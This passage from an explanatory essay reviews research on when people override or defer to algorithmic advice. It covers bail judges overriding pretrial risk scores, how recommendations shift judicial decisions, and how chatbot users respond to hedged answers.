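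The coding testers and the child-welfare workers differed mainly in what they knew. The testers saw a command in an unfamiliar project, while the workers had their own information about the case, like the officer in the earlier example who learns that an applicant's employer is about to close.

### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges also have information that an algorithm doesn't, but most seem to use it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

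These overrides are hard to judge because outcomes are visible only for people who were released. A detained defendant can't miss court, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary.

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm while holding leniency constant. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, a fair comparison is with the algorithm releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's released defendants misbehave more often, the judge is worse at choosing whom to release. But the algorithm's 80% includes some people whom the judge detained, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown.

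The missing information comes from other judges' decisions. The court assigned defendants to judges roughly at random within a shift, so each judge saw a similar mix. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the defendants they released show how the whole low-score group behaves. Where no judge released everyone in a group, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release.

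By this method, the misconduct rate would have been 13.8% among the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing (just over 80% of the total) and 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Among the defendants the judges did release, it was 15.9%, so on average they had chosen a slightly riskier group than if they had released people at random.

The researchers repeated the calculation at each judge's own release rate. They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random release, but this figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

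The judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may have given some kinds of misconduct more weight. When the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. The result holds across several cutoffs, but it comes from one city. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the sample of judges small.

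The successful 10% overrode about as often as the rest, so counting overrides would not have identified them. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not identify them either. The only clear predictor was a past job in law enforcement, and judges who had one were less likely to be in the successful group. Skill persisted, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

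The more successful judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

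Experiments show the same pattern on average, since Almog's participants also lost accuracy by keeping their own answers. Short experiments can't easily show that a few reviewers are consistently good, because each person makes few decisions. A bank could look for such reviewers with the same method if it assigned loan files to officers at random. It could use the most generous officers' loans to estimate how often applicants whom others refuse would repay, then give its best officers more freedom to override.

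The child-welfare workers appear to have overridden the algorithm more wisely than the judges, but the two studies measured different kinds of override. The workers caught faults in the data, which they could check against the records, while the judges disagreed with correctly calculated predictions. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The child-welfare study did not test whether workers could beat a correctly calculated score.

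### How a recommendation changes the decision

Field and laboratory figures for deference can look further apart than they are. *Man and machine* reports that judges followed one pretrial tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while participants in a laboratory study changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. These rates can't be compared directly because the first measures agreement and the second measures switching.

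A better field measure compares similar cases with and without a recommendation. Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The judges may have felt safer being lenient because they could point to the algorithm if a released defendant reoffended. The radiologists who expected the AI's verdict to stay on file may have felt the same.

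In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the algorithm's advice changed from release to detention, although defendants on either side of the cutoff had similar scores. This comparison isolates the effect of the recommendation, not of any disclosure. Judges saw a score for how dangerous a defendant seemed, but not how likely the score was to be wrong.

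### Questioning a chatbot

Chatbot conversations come closest to showing how people respond to stated uncertainty in ordinary use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's reply to each, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to let researchers use. An AI model sorted the replies into "checking" (asking for evidence or confirmation), "challenging" (disputing the answer) and "accepting" (carrying on without visible doubt). When an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, users checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time.

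Expressions of uncertainty made little difference. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after an answer that contained one, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high, after adjusting for topic, answer length, model and other factors. For example, if 10 users ask for support for every 100 who accept a confident answer, about 11 do so for every 100 who accept a hedged one. When people wanted technical help, uncertainty was associated with more checking but less challenging, perhaps because a hedged answer gives the user less to contradict.

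This result points in the same direction as the experiment on first-person doubt, but Biswas and Lin observed only associations. A chatbot may hedge more on hard questions, which people might check anyway. Biswas and Lin also did not know which answers were right and could not see whether users looked things up elsewhere, so a user who checked an answer without mentioning it would count as accepting it.

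Answers also often claimed support that users could not inspect. About 32% referred to research, experts, reports or other authorities, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when people exported the conversations. Even so, users who wanted to check a claim often had little to go on besides another answer from the same chatbot.

Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged about 71% of answers or more. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). The topic of the conversation and how far it had progressed predicted the user's reaction better than the features of the answer did, although neither predicted it well. A programmer who runs the suggested code finds out at once if it fails, a signal that someone asking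 for help with a letter doesn't get.
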